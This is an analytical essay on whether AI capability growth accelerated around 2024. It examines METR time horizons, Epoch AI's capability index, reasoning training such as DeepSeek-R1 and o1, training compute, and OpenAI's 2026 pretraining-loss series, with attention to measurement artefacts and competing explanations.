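METR's change of task suite raised the measured growth rate by about a quarter, but both suites show an acceleration. The software that runs the tests also affects the measured rate. When METR switched software but kept the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The average doubling time between those two models is 135 days on the old software and 106 on the new. Much of this difference may be chance, since the intervals overlap widely, and METR attributes only a small share of the revisions to the software. A discrepancy of about a quarter in the growth rate could account for part of a reported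 40% acceleration, but it is too small to explain a doubling.

#### Few long tasks and an assumed curve

*How to game the METR plot* objects that frontier models had horizons of between one and four hours in 2025, a range in which METR's original suite had only 14 tasks. One or two extra successes could therefore raise a model's estimated horizon considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours and none of the six between two and four hours. Its estimated horizon of 59 minutes depended on how the curve fit these two results.

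The essay's author also suspects that the logistic curve makes a steady exponential almost inevitable, having recovered much the same trend from each model's overall accuracy alone, with the steepness β fixed at 0.7. In the comments, a METR employee who was not speaking for the organisation replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in the logarithm of task length and still found exponential growth. Another commenter estimated success rates from nearby tasks only, without assuming any overall curve, and found a similar trend with wider intervals. The author then leaned towards thinking that the choice of curve does not matter.

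These replies defend the exponential trend, but none of them tests the break directly. They make it less likely, though, that the logistic curve produced the break. The shortage of tasks is harder to answer, because it most affects the models that came after the break.

#### The 50% and 80% horizons

The 50% horizon can grow faster than the 80% horizon if newer models succeed at some very long tasks but remain unreliable on shorter ones. Their fitted curves would then be shallower, and the 50% horizon would overstate the gain in dependable ability. Suppose the slope β fell from 1 to 0.7 over two years. The 80% horizon would go from a quarter of the 50% horizon to about a seventh, which means it would grow by 0.86 fewer doublings. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four adds 2.6 doublings in two years, so even a divergence this large would leave about two thirds of the acceleration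 in the 80% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found nearly identical long-run doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude, so it is uncertain how well they can be used to check the 50% figures.

#### Training towards the benchmarks

Models may have improved more on the tests than at other work. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the topics of METR's longer tasks are public and that many of them involve cybersecurity or machine learning, which developers have commercial reasons to target anyway. Even without cheating, a company that trains its models heavily on programming will raise their time horizons faster than their ability at most other things.

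Ho and colleagues looked for this effect. They split recent benchmarks into those with published results from at least one major developer and those with none, then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers report, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of similar size (average p-value 0.22).

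The break raised the measured growth rate by about 0.34 units a year. If the entire difference of 0.12 had arisen after April 2024, it would account for about four months of that extra growth. Gaming of particular benchmarks thus looks too small to explain the break. But the test cannot rule out a broader effect, in which training on math and code raises scores on both groups of benchmarks. WeirdML, which the researchers classed among the benchmarks that developers do not report, is also suggestive because its second version shows no acceleration.

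#### The arbitrary scale of the ECI

The size of an ECI point depends on the S-shaped curve that links capability to benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0 and 100%. It explained the scores (R² of 0.868 against 0.864) and predicted held-out scores about as well as the S-shaped curve did, so the data cannot establish which is right. If the true curve stretches the scale above GPT-4's level, steady progress would look like acceleration once models passed that level.

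A stretched scale would affect all models that pass the same level, whether or not they reason at length. Measured progress in non-reasoning models did speed up at that level, in the months after GPT-4 Turbo. A stretched scale could explain this, but so could faster progress in all kinds of models.

Stretching the scale can change the size of the jump and the ratio of the slopes, but not the order of the models. In December 2024, o1 scored 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 did two months later, and it would still rank higher on a stretched scale. The advantage of reasoning models therefore does not depend on the choice of units.

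#### One artefact in both measures

That the ECI and the time horizon agree is among the best reasons to believe in the break, but the two measures might share a flaw. Both join older, easier tests to newer, harder ones that require many steps in a row. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR's original suite combined 66 single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of one minute to 30 hours, and seven research tasks of at least eight hours.

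Scores on long tasks can rise abruptly while the underlying skill improves steadily. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. If its success per step rises to 97%, its score on single-step tasks gains only two points, but its score on 20-step tasks rises to 54%. Both indices could therefore bend upwards when the frontier moved from single-step tests to long ones, even if progress on single steps continued at the same pace.

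The ECI is partly protected because its fit estimates a separate steepness for each benchmark, but this works only if all benchmarks follow curves of the same basic shape. METR fits one curve across all three groups of tasks, so its measure is more vulnerable. The timing is still evidence against a simple version of the objection, because GPT-4's horizon was already several minutes in March 2023, far beyond the single-step tasks, and growth did not speed up until about a year later.

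The objection casts doubt on the claim that AI ability in general began to grow faster, but it matters less for forecasts of when models will complete month-long software tasks. Those forecasts depend on the trend in task length, and a faster rise in that length brings the date forward even if success per step improves at the old pace.

#### A break in math and programming

The acceleration is best supported for programming and math. Epoch AI notes that the three metrics that show it are concentrated in these fields, where developers have focused their efforts and a computer can check the answer. Progress on tasks without easily checked answers may not have accelerated as much.

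Capability levels can also differ greatly between domains. METR reports that time horizons in math are similar to those in software, but that those for visual computer use, in which a model has to operate a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter. A break in the software trend is weak evidence about the slope in a domain so far behind, and neither the ECI nor METR's main series measures that slope.

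## What caused the 2024 acceleration?

The leading explanation is reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that turns a language model into a reasoning model. It depends on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which would explain why the acceleration is clearest in math and programming. The first reasoning models also came out in 2024. However, several trend fits place the break months before they appeared, and some models without this training were already improving quickly.

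### How reasoning training works

OpenAI published few details of how it trained o1. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was more open. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they trained a model called R1-Zero by RL alone, starting from a pretrained network and using no examples of human reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions in math, programming or logic and went as follows:

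1. The model writes 16 attempts at each question. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores each attempt. For a math problem it compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem it runs the code on test cases. Attempts also earn credit for keeping the reasoning and the answer in separate, marked parts.
3. The training procedure compares each attempt with the others at the same question.
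4. It adjusts the network to make the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. Limits on the size of each adjustment keep the training stable.

The comparison in step 3 uses this formula, where r is an attempt's score and A is the strength and direction of the adjustment:

A = (r − mean of the 16 scores) / (standard deviation of the 16 scores)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, A is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. If only one succeeds, its A is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, their scores are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

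The method therefore needs a model that can already solve the problem occasionally. In 16 attempts, a model with a 5% success rate has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once, while one with a 0.1% success rate has only a 1.6% chance. This may be one reason the method became productive when it did. Guo and colleagues argue that their pretrained model already had much of the necessary potential because it had been trained on a great deal of math and code.

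The procedure doesn't reward length, but R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, and the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong US high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped, which is direct evidence that allowing longer reasoning raises scores.

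OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, had already reported a similar pattern. Two charts show o1's AIME accuracy rising, one with the compute spent on RL and the other with the compute spent on answering. Both use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each further gain requires multiplying the compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* warns that the two scales probably cover very different amounts of compute. A developer also pays for training once but for answering every time someone uses the model, so the charts don't show which kind of compute improves accuracy more cheaply.

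The announcement also gives AIME results for single answers and for a majority vote among 64 answers:

| Model | Single answer | Majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

When OpenAI drew 1,000 answers from o1 and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, accuracy reached 93%.

### Why this could produce a jump and a steeper slope

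Developers can apply reasoning training to a model they have already pretrained, so the first gain can arrive in a single release. Comparing pairs of models with and without this training gives a rough idea of how large the gain is. The table shows ECI scores and time horizons published by Epoch AI, and the time horizons come from METR's old task suite.

| Without reasoning training → with it | ECI | 50% time horizon |
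|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 18 → 27 minutes |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) → o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 9 → 39 minutes |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct → Thinking | 139.0 → 144.8 | not in the data |

The DeepSeek and Qwen pairs gained about 6 points, close to the 4.7-point gap between Epoch AI's lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models in September 2024. The GPT-4o pair gained much more, but OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, and other improvements may have contributed. The DeepSeek pair may understate the effect, because DeepSeek had partly trained V3 on the output of an early version of R1.

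The slope can rise too if developers keep increasing the new inputs. Suppose that capability C depends on pretraining compute P, RL compute R and compute per answer T in this way:

C = k + a · log P + b · log R + c · log T

If developers multiply each input by a fixed factor every year, each term adds a fixed number of points a year. In an invented example, growth in pretraining adds 6 points a year, and each tenfold increase in R or T adds 4 points. A developer then gains 6 points a year if it holds R and T constant, and 14 if it multiplies both by ten every year. The extra 8 points a year last only while R and T keep growing at that rate.

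RL compute had room to grow. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* cites an estimate that DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of R1, while leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model.

OpenAI's reasoning models kept improving after the initial jump. On METR's old suite, the time horizon rose from 22 minutes for o1-preview in September 2024 to 39 for o1 and 91 for o3 in April 2025, doubling every 106 days. A later version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that o3 lay significantly above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006).

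### The timing problem

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI dated the break in the ECI to 8 April, with a 90% interval ending on 19 August, more than three weeks before that release. Some fits to METR's time horizons put the bend as early as February, although Epoch AI's fit to the same data puts it in October. If the earlier dates are right, reasoning models could not have caused the acceleration.

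But the fitting method can make the break look earlier than it was. Epoch AI's fit forces its two segments to meet, so it can't show the jump of September 2024, when Epoch AI's separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models were 4.7 points apart. The reasoning line rises about 7.8 points a year faster, so if it is extended backwards, it meets the non-reasoning line 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. A connected fit will therefore tend to put the bend between February and September, even if nothing changed before September. Epoch AI's interval doesn't correct for this, because every refit also forced the segments to meet.

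This explains only part of the acceleration, because non-reasoning models also sped up after the flat year. They gained about 11 points a year from April 2024 to February 2025, closer to the 14 for reasoning models than to the 6 for non-reasoning models over the full period.

Time horizons also rose quickly between two non-reasoning models. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes in February 2024, and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 29.6 minutes that October. That is a doubling every 107 days, almost the same as the 109 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for all models since 2024 on the old suite.

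But that comparison starts during the stall. From the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the horizon doubled every 196 days, which is the long-run rate. Non-reasoning models may therefore have spent most of 2024 recovering from the stall, before reasoning models pushed the frontier above the old trend. This would fit both the early bend in some analyses and the October date in Epoch AI's.

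But the recovery needs a separate explanation, and it may have been the start of a lasting change. Epoch AI's non-reasoning series ends in February 2025, too soon to show whether those models would have kept gaining 11 points a year.

### RL, data and agent training before o1

RL can improve a model without teaching it to write long chains of thought. A developer can, for example, reward short pieces of code that pass their tests. If Anthropic or others did this on a large scale before September 2024, RL could have caused the early part of the acceleration even though reasoning models did not.

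The Claude 3.5 Sonnet models make this plausible. Between the June and October versions, the time horizon rose from 18.7 to 29.6 minutes and the ECI from 130.0 to 134.3. The October version's horizon was longer than o1-preview's 22 minutes and slightly longer than DeepSeek-R1's 27 minutes, although R1 scored 5.4 points higher on the ECI. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but long written reasoning was evidently not necessary to reach this level on METR's tasks. The improvement between versions could have come from RL on programming tasks, better examples of good work, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which without a detailed account of the training.

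DeepSeek-R1 had extensive RL training on math and contest programming but little on ordinary software work. Guo and colleagues did not apply large-scale RL to software engineering because checking each attempt takes too long. They report no huge improvement over DeepSeek-V3 on software engineering benchmarks and list tool use among R1's weaknesses. When Epoch AI launched its capabilities index (ECI), 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship held for R1, its gain of 6.6 points should have multiplied the horizon by 2.5, but the horizon rose by a factor of only 1.5. The gap suggests that the faster growth in time horizons required training on software tasks or tools as well as general practice in reasoning.

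Training as an agent could help with long tasks in particular. An AI agent takes an action, such as running a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so one mistake need not be fatal if the agent can recover. Kwa and colleagues compared 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by o1:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
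| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong calculation or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Poor plan or choice of tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The sharp fall in repeated actions fits agent training, but it could equally come from reasoning training, since R1-Zero learned to reconsider its approach from problems that involved no agent work. The rows also don't measure how often each model makes a given mistake, because o1 solved more tasks and so failed on harder ones.

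Better training data is the least visible of these candidates. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 4 points higher on the ECI than the original, with the same estimated training compute, so changes after pretraining can raise scores considerably. But the update came two months after R1, and DeepSeek may have trained it on R1's solutions. Once reasoning models exist, developers can use their output to train other models, so a gain from better data may be an indirect gain from RL. Training on such output cannot explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's progress in June 2024 unless Anthropic already had an unreleased reasoning model.

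### Training compute, investment and talent

Larger training runs don't seem to explain the acceleration, because the compute used to train leading models grew more slowly after the break than before it. According to Epoch AI's estimates for the models on METR's chart, training compute grew about 11,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or roughly sixteenfold a year. It then grew only about threefold from GPT-4 to GPT-5, over almost two and a half years.

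The estimates are rough, but the conclusion holds across their range. Even the low end for GPT-4 and the high end for GPT-5 imply a 24-fold increase, which is less than fourfold a year. This doesn't settle how much pretraining contributed to the later gains.

Comparisons between individual models also weaken the case that training compute caused the acceleration. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later. Grok 4's horizon was 110 minutes, while GPT-5's was 137. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a horizon of 42 minutes, about eight times GPT-4's, with less than a quarter of the training compute.

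Investment could also have contributed by paying for research staff, experiments, RL problems and the computers that run the finished models. The evidence against larger training runs as the cause does not rule these out. But spending and hiring usually grow gradually, so they would be more likely to bend the trend smoothly than to add several points in one release.

They should also help across most subjects, whereas the gains from reasoning are uneven. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared models with and without reasoning training and found essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks. Scores barely rose on GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photo was taken, and on a creative writing benchmark, but they rose sharply on OTIS Mock AIME. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* likewise contrasts o1's large gains in math and programming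 contests with its modest scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

The uneven pattern supports RL on checkable tasks as the cause, though not decisively. Buying more data or hiring more experts in math and programming would produce a similar pattern. Reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, so easy checking is not the whole explanation.

Talent is harder still to test. More or better researchers may have led to the discovery of reasoning training, in which case talent would have contributed to the acceleration through RL and would not be a rival explanation to it. A case for talent as a separate cause would need a measure of the research workforce that changed around 2024, before the scores did. Epoch AI's analyses of the break include no such measure.

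### Training and thinking time

Reasoning models write much more before they answer, so some of their advantage comes from inference compute. But the AIME results show that spending more inference compute on repeated answers would not have been enough on its own. A majority vote among 64 answers used about 64 times as much compute as one answer but raised GPT-4o's accuracy by only 4 points, leaving it far below the 44.6% that o1-preview achieved with a single answer. The comparison doesn't establish how well GPT-4o would have used one very long answer.

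Epoch AI tried to measure the two contributions in a common unit, pretraining compute. It first fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores within a family of models. It then used the curve to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would need to match a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the amount it had actually used.

For o1 and GPT-4o, the result was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across all the models and benchmarks studied, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning training most likely produced this improvement while adding less than 20% to the training compute.

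To separate the effects of training and longer thinking, Epoch AI compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running the newer model with extended thinking off and on. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

This split is fragile because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. The share assigned to training also includes some extra inference compute, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off. Turning extended thinking on multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20.

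*Think Fast* (June 2026) measures time horizons for models that aren't allowed to write a chain of thought. Their horizon doubles every 373 days, about half the speed of the usual trend. However, the 95% interval of 167 to 691 days includes METR's long-run figure of about 196 days, so the result is compatible with no slowdown.

If the central estimate is right, about half of the usual growth depends on what models write before they answer. The rest comes from improvements that work without it, such as better pretraining. But the result does not identify the cause of the 2024 break, because earlier models also did better when they wrote out intermediate steps. A direct test would compare growth without those steps before and after the break. The interval is already wide for a single growth rate, though, and splitting the data would make each estimate less certain.

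The restriction also confounds RL with inference compute, because it removes both the extra computation and the chance to use a skill the model learned through RL. A model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly when it has to answer at once, and its score would then understate what RL taught it.

The available data are not enough to separate the effects of RL, inference compute and long written reasoning. Epoch AI notes that all three spread within a few months of one another, and they also depend on one another, since RL makes long written reasoning productive and that reasoning requires inference compute. Together they are the best-supported explanation for the jump in September 2024 and for much of the faster growth since. The evidence is much weaker for the months before September, when better data, agent training, earlier RL and recovery from the stall are all plausible causes.

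Whether RL or inference compute contributed more still matters for forecasts. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* cites the philosopher Toby Ord's view that inference scaling has been the main driver, which would imply an early return to pre-2024 rates. If RL has been the main driver, the pace depends on how long developers can keep increasing RL training. A cleaner experiment would give copies of one pretrained network different amounts of RL, then test each copy at several limits on answer length. This would show how much each input adds and how much the benefit of one depends on the other.

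## Did the returns to pretraining fall?

In the autumn of 2024, while the frontier was rising faster on both the ECI and the time horizon, journalists began to report that larger pretraining runs no longer paid off. If they were right, the acceleration depended entirely on reinforcement learning and inference compute. But the headlines that declared scaling dead ran together three different claims:

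- When developers added compute, the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) no longer fell as much as the established formula predicts.
- The loss still fell as predicted, but each fall brought a smaller gain in useful ability.
- Developers were adding less compute to pretraining than before.

The difference matters for forecasts. Larger computers would do little for pretraining if the formula had failed, but if developers had only held back, pretraining could speed up again once they had enough chips and a reason to use them.

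### Diminishing returns are part of the scaling law

A model's pretraining loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A scaling law is a formula that relates the loss to the resources used in training.

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions:

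L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with infinite parameters and text, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training takes about 6 · N · D arithmetic operations.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The parameter term is then 0.083 and the data term 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.937. A developer with ten times the compute can multiply both N and D by about 3.16, the square root of ten. This divides the parameter term by 1.48 and the data term by 1.38, and the loss falls to 1.865. Repeating the step gives these values:

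| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | |
| 10 | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each fall in loss is about 29% smaller than the one before and takes ten times as much compute. If a developer's latest tenfold increase in compute helped less than the previous one, that is what the law predicts. A loss clearly above the predicted value for a known amount of compute and data would be evidence against the law.

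A shortage of text slows the fall in loss further, even if the formula still holds. If a developer has no more text and spends the whole tenfold increase on parameters, the loss falls by 0.045 instead of 0.072. Even an infinitely large model could not get the loss below 1.853, the sum of E and the unchanged data term, whereas a hundredfold increase split between parameters and text reaches 1.814.

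### The slowdown debate of 2024 and 2025

The technology news site The Information set off the debate in November 2024 with a report on OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion. According to its sources, Orion improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it might not be reliably better at coding. In December, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He argued that computing power was still growing but the supply of text was not, because there is only one internet. This is the case above in which D stops growing.

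OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says the model disappointed many observers. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet (the informal name for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024). Claude 3.6 Sonnet was also the smaller model.

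None of this showed that the loss had departed from the scaling law. The Orion reports described how well the model seemed to perform various tasks, and OpenAI published no losses that outsiders could compare with a prediction. Compute also grew less than it had between earlier GPT generations. Transformer puts those earlier increases at roughly a hundredfold, while Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, put the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 at roughly tenfold when the model came out. In the table above, a hundredfold increase from the first row lowers the loss by 0.123 and a tenfold increase lowers it by 0.072, so a smaller improvement was to be expected.

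GPT-4.5 scored more than 10 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but it also came out after o1, which had scored even higher. Customers compared GPT-4.5 with the best model they could buy. That comparison is good evidence that RL had become a cheaper way to raise scores, but poor evidence of how much capability each reduction in loss added, because the models also differed in their later training.

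The argument resumed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and several newspapers and magazines asked whether AI had hit a wall. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* replied that critics were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models outperformed GPT-4. This is good evidence that AI progress as a whole had not stopped, but it doesn't show that the returns to pretraining held up, because much of the gain came from reasoning training.

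#### Why OpenAI held back

The claim about compute has the best evidence. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first numbered GPT model to use less than its predecessor. If OpenAI had kept to the old pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations for pretraining alone.

One reason was a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics processors at the start of 2025, and a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Transformer concluded that OpenAI would have had to tie up around half of its processors for three months, but it needed many of them to serve users and run experiments. The old pace was also hard to sustain. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considered unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three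 years still requires nearly fivefold annual growth.

The other reason was that OpenAI had a better use for its processors. RL was giving large gains for little compute, so a company could sensibly stop enlarging its pretraining runs even if the scaling law held exactly. OpenAI didn't apply the new training to GPT-4.5, its strongest pretrained model. Epoch AI's explanation is that scaling up the later stages of training requires many experiments, which use more compute on a large model, and a lot of high-quality data, which takes time to prepare. OpenAI was short of time, since Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. So it did as much of this training as it could on a smaller model.

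If these explanations were right, the pause would end when chips became more plentiful and RL stopped giving large gains for little compute. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not dead, and researchers at Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. People who thought training text had run out or the scaling law had failed had no reason to expect the pause to end.

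### OpenAI's perplexity series

Outsiders could not test these predictions directly until November 2026, when OpenAI published losses for its models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which proposes the loss as a shared measure for safety standards and for limits on AI development. The losses are for base models, which are models as they come out of pretraining. OpenAI measured them on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training text.

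Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss. If a model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to three successive tokens in a text, the values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, so the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. The losses on OpenAI's code are not comparable with the Chinchilla values above, because code is more predictable than most writing.

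Pachocki links particular losses to particular abilities. The second column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Advanced abilities in cybersecurity and math |
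| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open math problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

METR soon analysed the losses, which OpenAI had published for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a two-segment linear fit that excludes OpenAI's internal model. In this fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 into the 0.68 to 0.70 window would take about five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

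The slow rate before 2026 includes an even flatter period after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A fall of 0.022 a year over three and a half years adds up to about 0.08, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, accordingly sees little change in OpenAI's base models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and marked improvement since GPT-5.3. He attributes OpenAI's progress in the flat years almost entirely to training after pretraining and the move to reasoning models.

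GPT-4.5 is the exception. Mowshowitz notes that it scores about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later, and attributes GPT-4.5's lower loss to its size. This counts against treating GPT-4.5 as proof that the scaling law had failed, because OpenAI trained a much larger model and it predicted text better than the smaller models released before and after it. We don't know whether its loss fell by as much as the scaling law predicted, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date and leaves out training compute.

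Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, reads the same chart as confirming that pretraining never stopped working and only got less attention than RL. The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The fall in 2026 shows that better pretraining was still possible, as Raschka says, and the flat stretch shows that, apart from GPT-4.5, the models OpenAI released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 made little use of that possibility. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute, the plot that could test the scaling law.

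Efficiency could also have improved during the flat stretch. According to Obsolete, the price of processing a million tokens was $37.50 on GPT-4 and $3.44 on GPT-5. Price can differ from the cost of running a model, but a fall this large suggests that GPT-5 was much cheaper to run. If OpenAI matched GPT-4's loss with a far cheaper model, its pretraining methods had improved, and it had used the improvement to lower cost instead of loss.

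OpenAI may also have kept the same pretrained network through several releases, in which case the loss could not have changed. In April 2026 the company's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train", according to *GPT 6*, a running log of news about OpenAI's models. It would be odd to describe GPT-5.5 that way if every release had a new base.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to the automation of research. This fits the prediction that the pause would end when OpenAI had more chips. But he doesn't separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods, and OpenAI gives no figures for either.

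### How far can the perplexity series be trusted?

The chart comes from one company, which chose the test text and ran the tests. A distortion could make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were, the later fall look steeper, or both.

#### Tokenizers

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to o200k with GPT-4o. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this.

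Suppose the old tokenizer divides a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 950. If GPT-4's loss is 0.91 per token with the old tokenizer, its total loss on the file is 910. A model that predicts the file equally well with the new tokenizer has the same total, but its loss per token is 910/950, or 0.96. It would look 0.05 worse than GPT-4 although it was just as good, and a model that had improved by 0.05 would look unchanged.

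An uncorrected switch of this kind could have hidden real progress after GPT-4. The 5% difference in this example is invented, but a hidden gain of 0.05 spread over three and a half years would add about 0.014 a year to the earlier rate. The later rate would then be about four times the earlier one instead of seven. The switch can't explain the steep fall, which began long after GPT-4o. A tokenizer change could explain the fall only if OpenAI had switched again in 2026, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

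Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the problem. This is the total loss divided by the length of the original text in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer, and by ln 2 to convert it into bits. Mowshowitz quotes a statement in which Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using this measure to compare companies.

#### A small and unusual test set

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, noting that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out data.

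A small sample makes each loss less precise, but chance alone probably didn't cause the break. All the models are tested on the same text, so if it happens to be unusually hard or easy, their losses mostly shift together and the differences between them remain. For chance to explain the break, the text would have to be unusually easy for the 2026 models in particular.

A change in training data is a more plausible source of distortion. If OpenAI has recently trained its models on a larger share of code, or on code more like its own, their loss on its codebase would fall faster than their loss on general text. Raschka lists choosing how much code to include in the training mix among the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. Pachocki warns that performance on code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. He chose the codebase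 because OpenAI relies on it most today. A second series on general text would show whether the acceleration extends beyond code.

Microsoft provided a limited outside check by testing its own MAI-2 Base on the same text, with the same tokenizer and OpenAI's permission. The model's log-perplexity was 0.819, which Suleyman described as close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If OpenAI's recent models did well only because they had trained on code resembling the test set, MAI-2 Base should have done much worse, assuming Microsoft had no such code. But this is only one model, and the comparison would be more informative if MAI-2 also had a known score on a general measure such as the ECI.

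#### The unknown floor

Even a perfect measurement of the loss would not show how much further it could fall. Some of the code is unpredictable however good the model is, and Pachocki says that nobody knows how much. The loss due to this unpredictability is the term E in the Chinchilla law, and only the loss above E can shrink.

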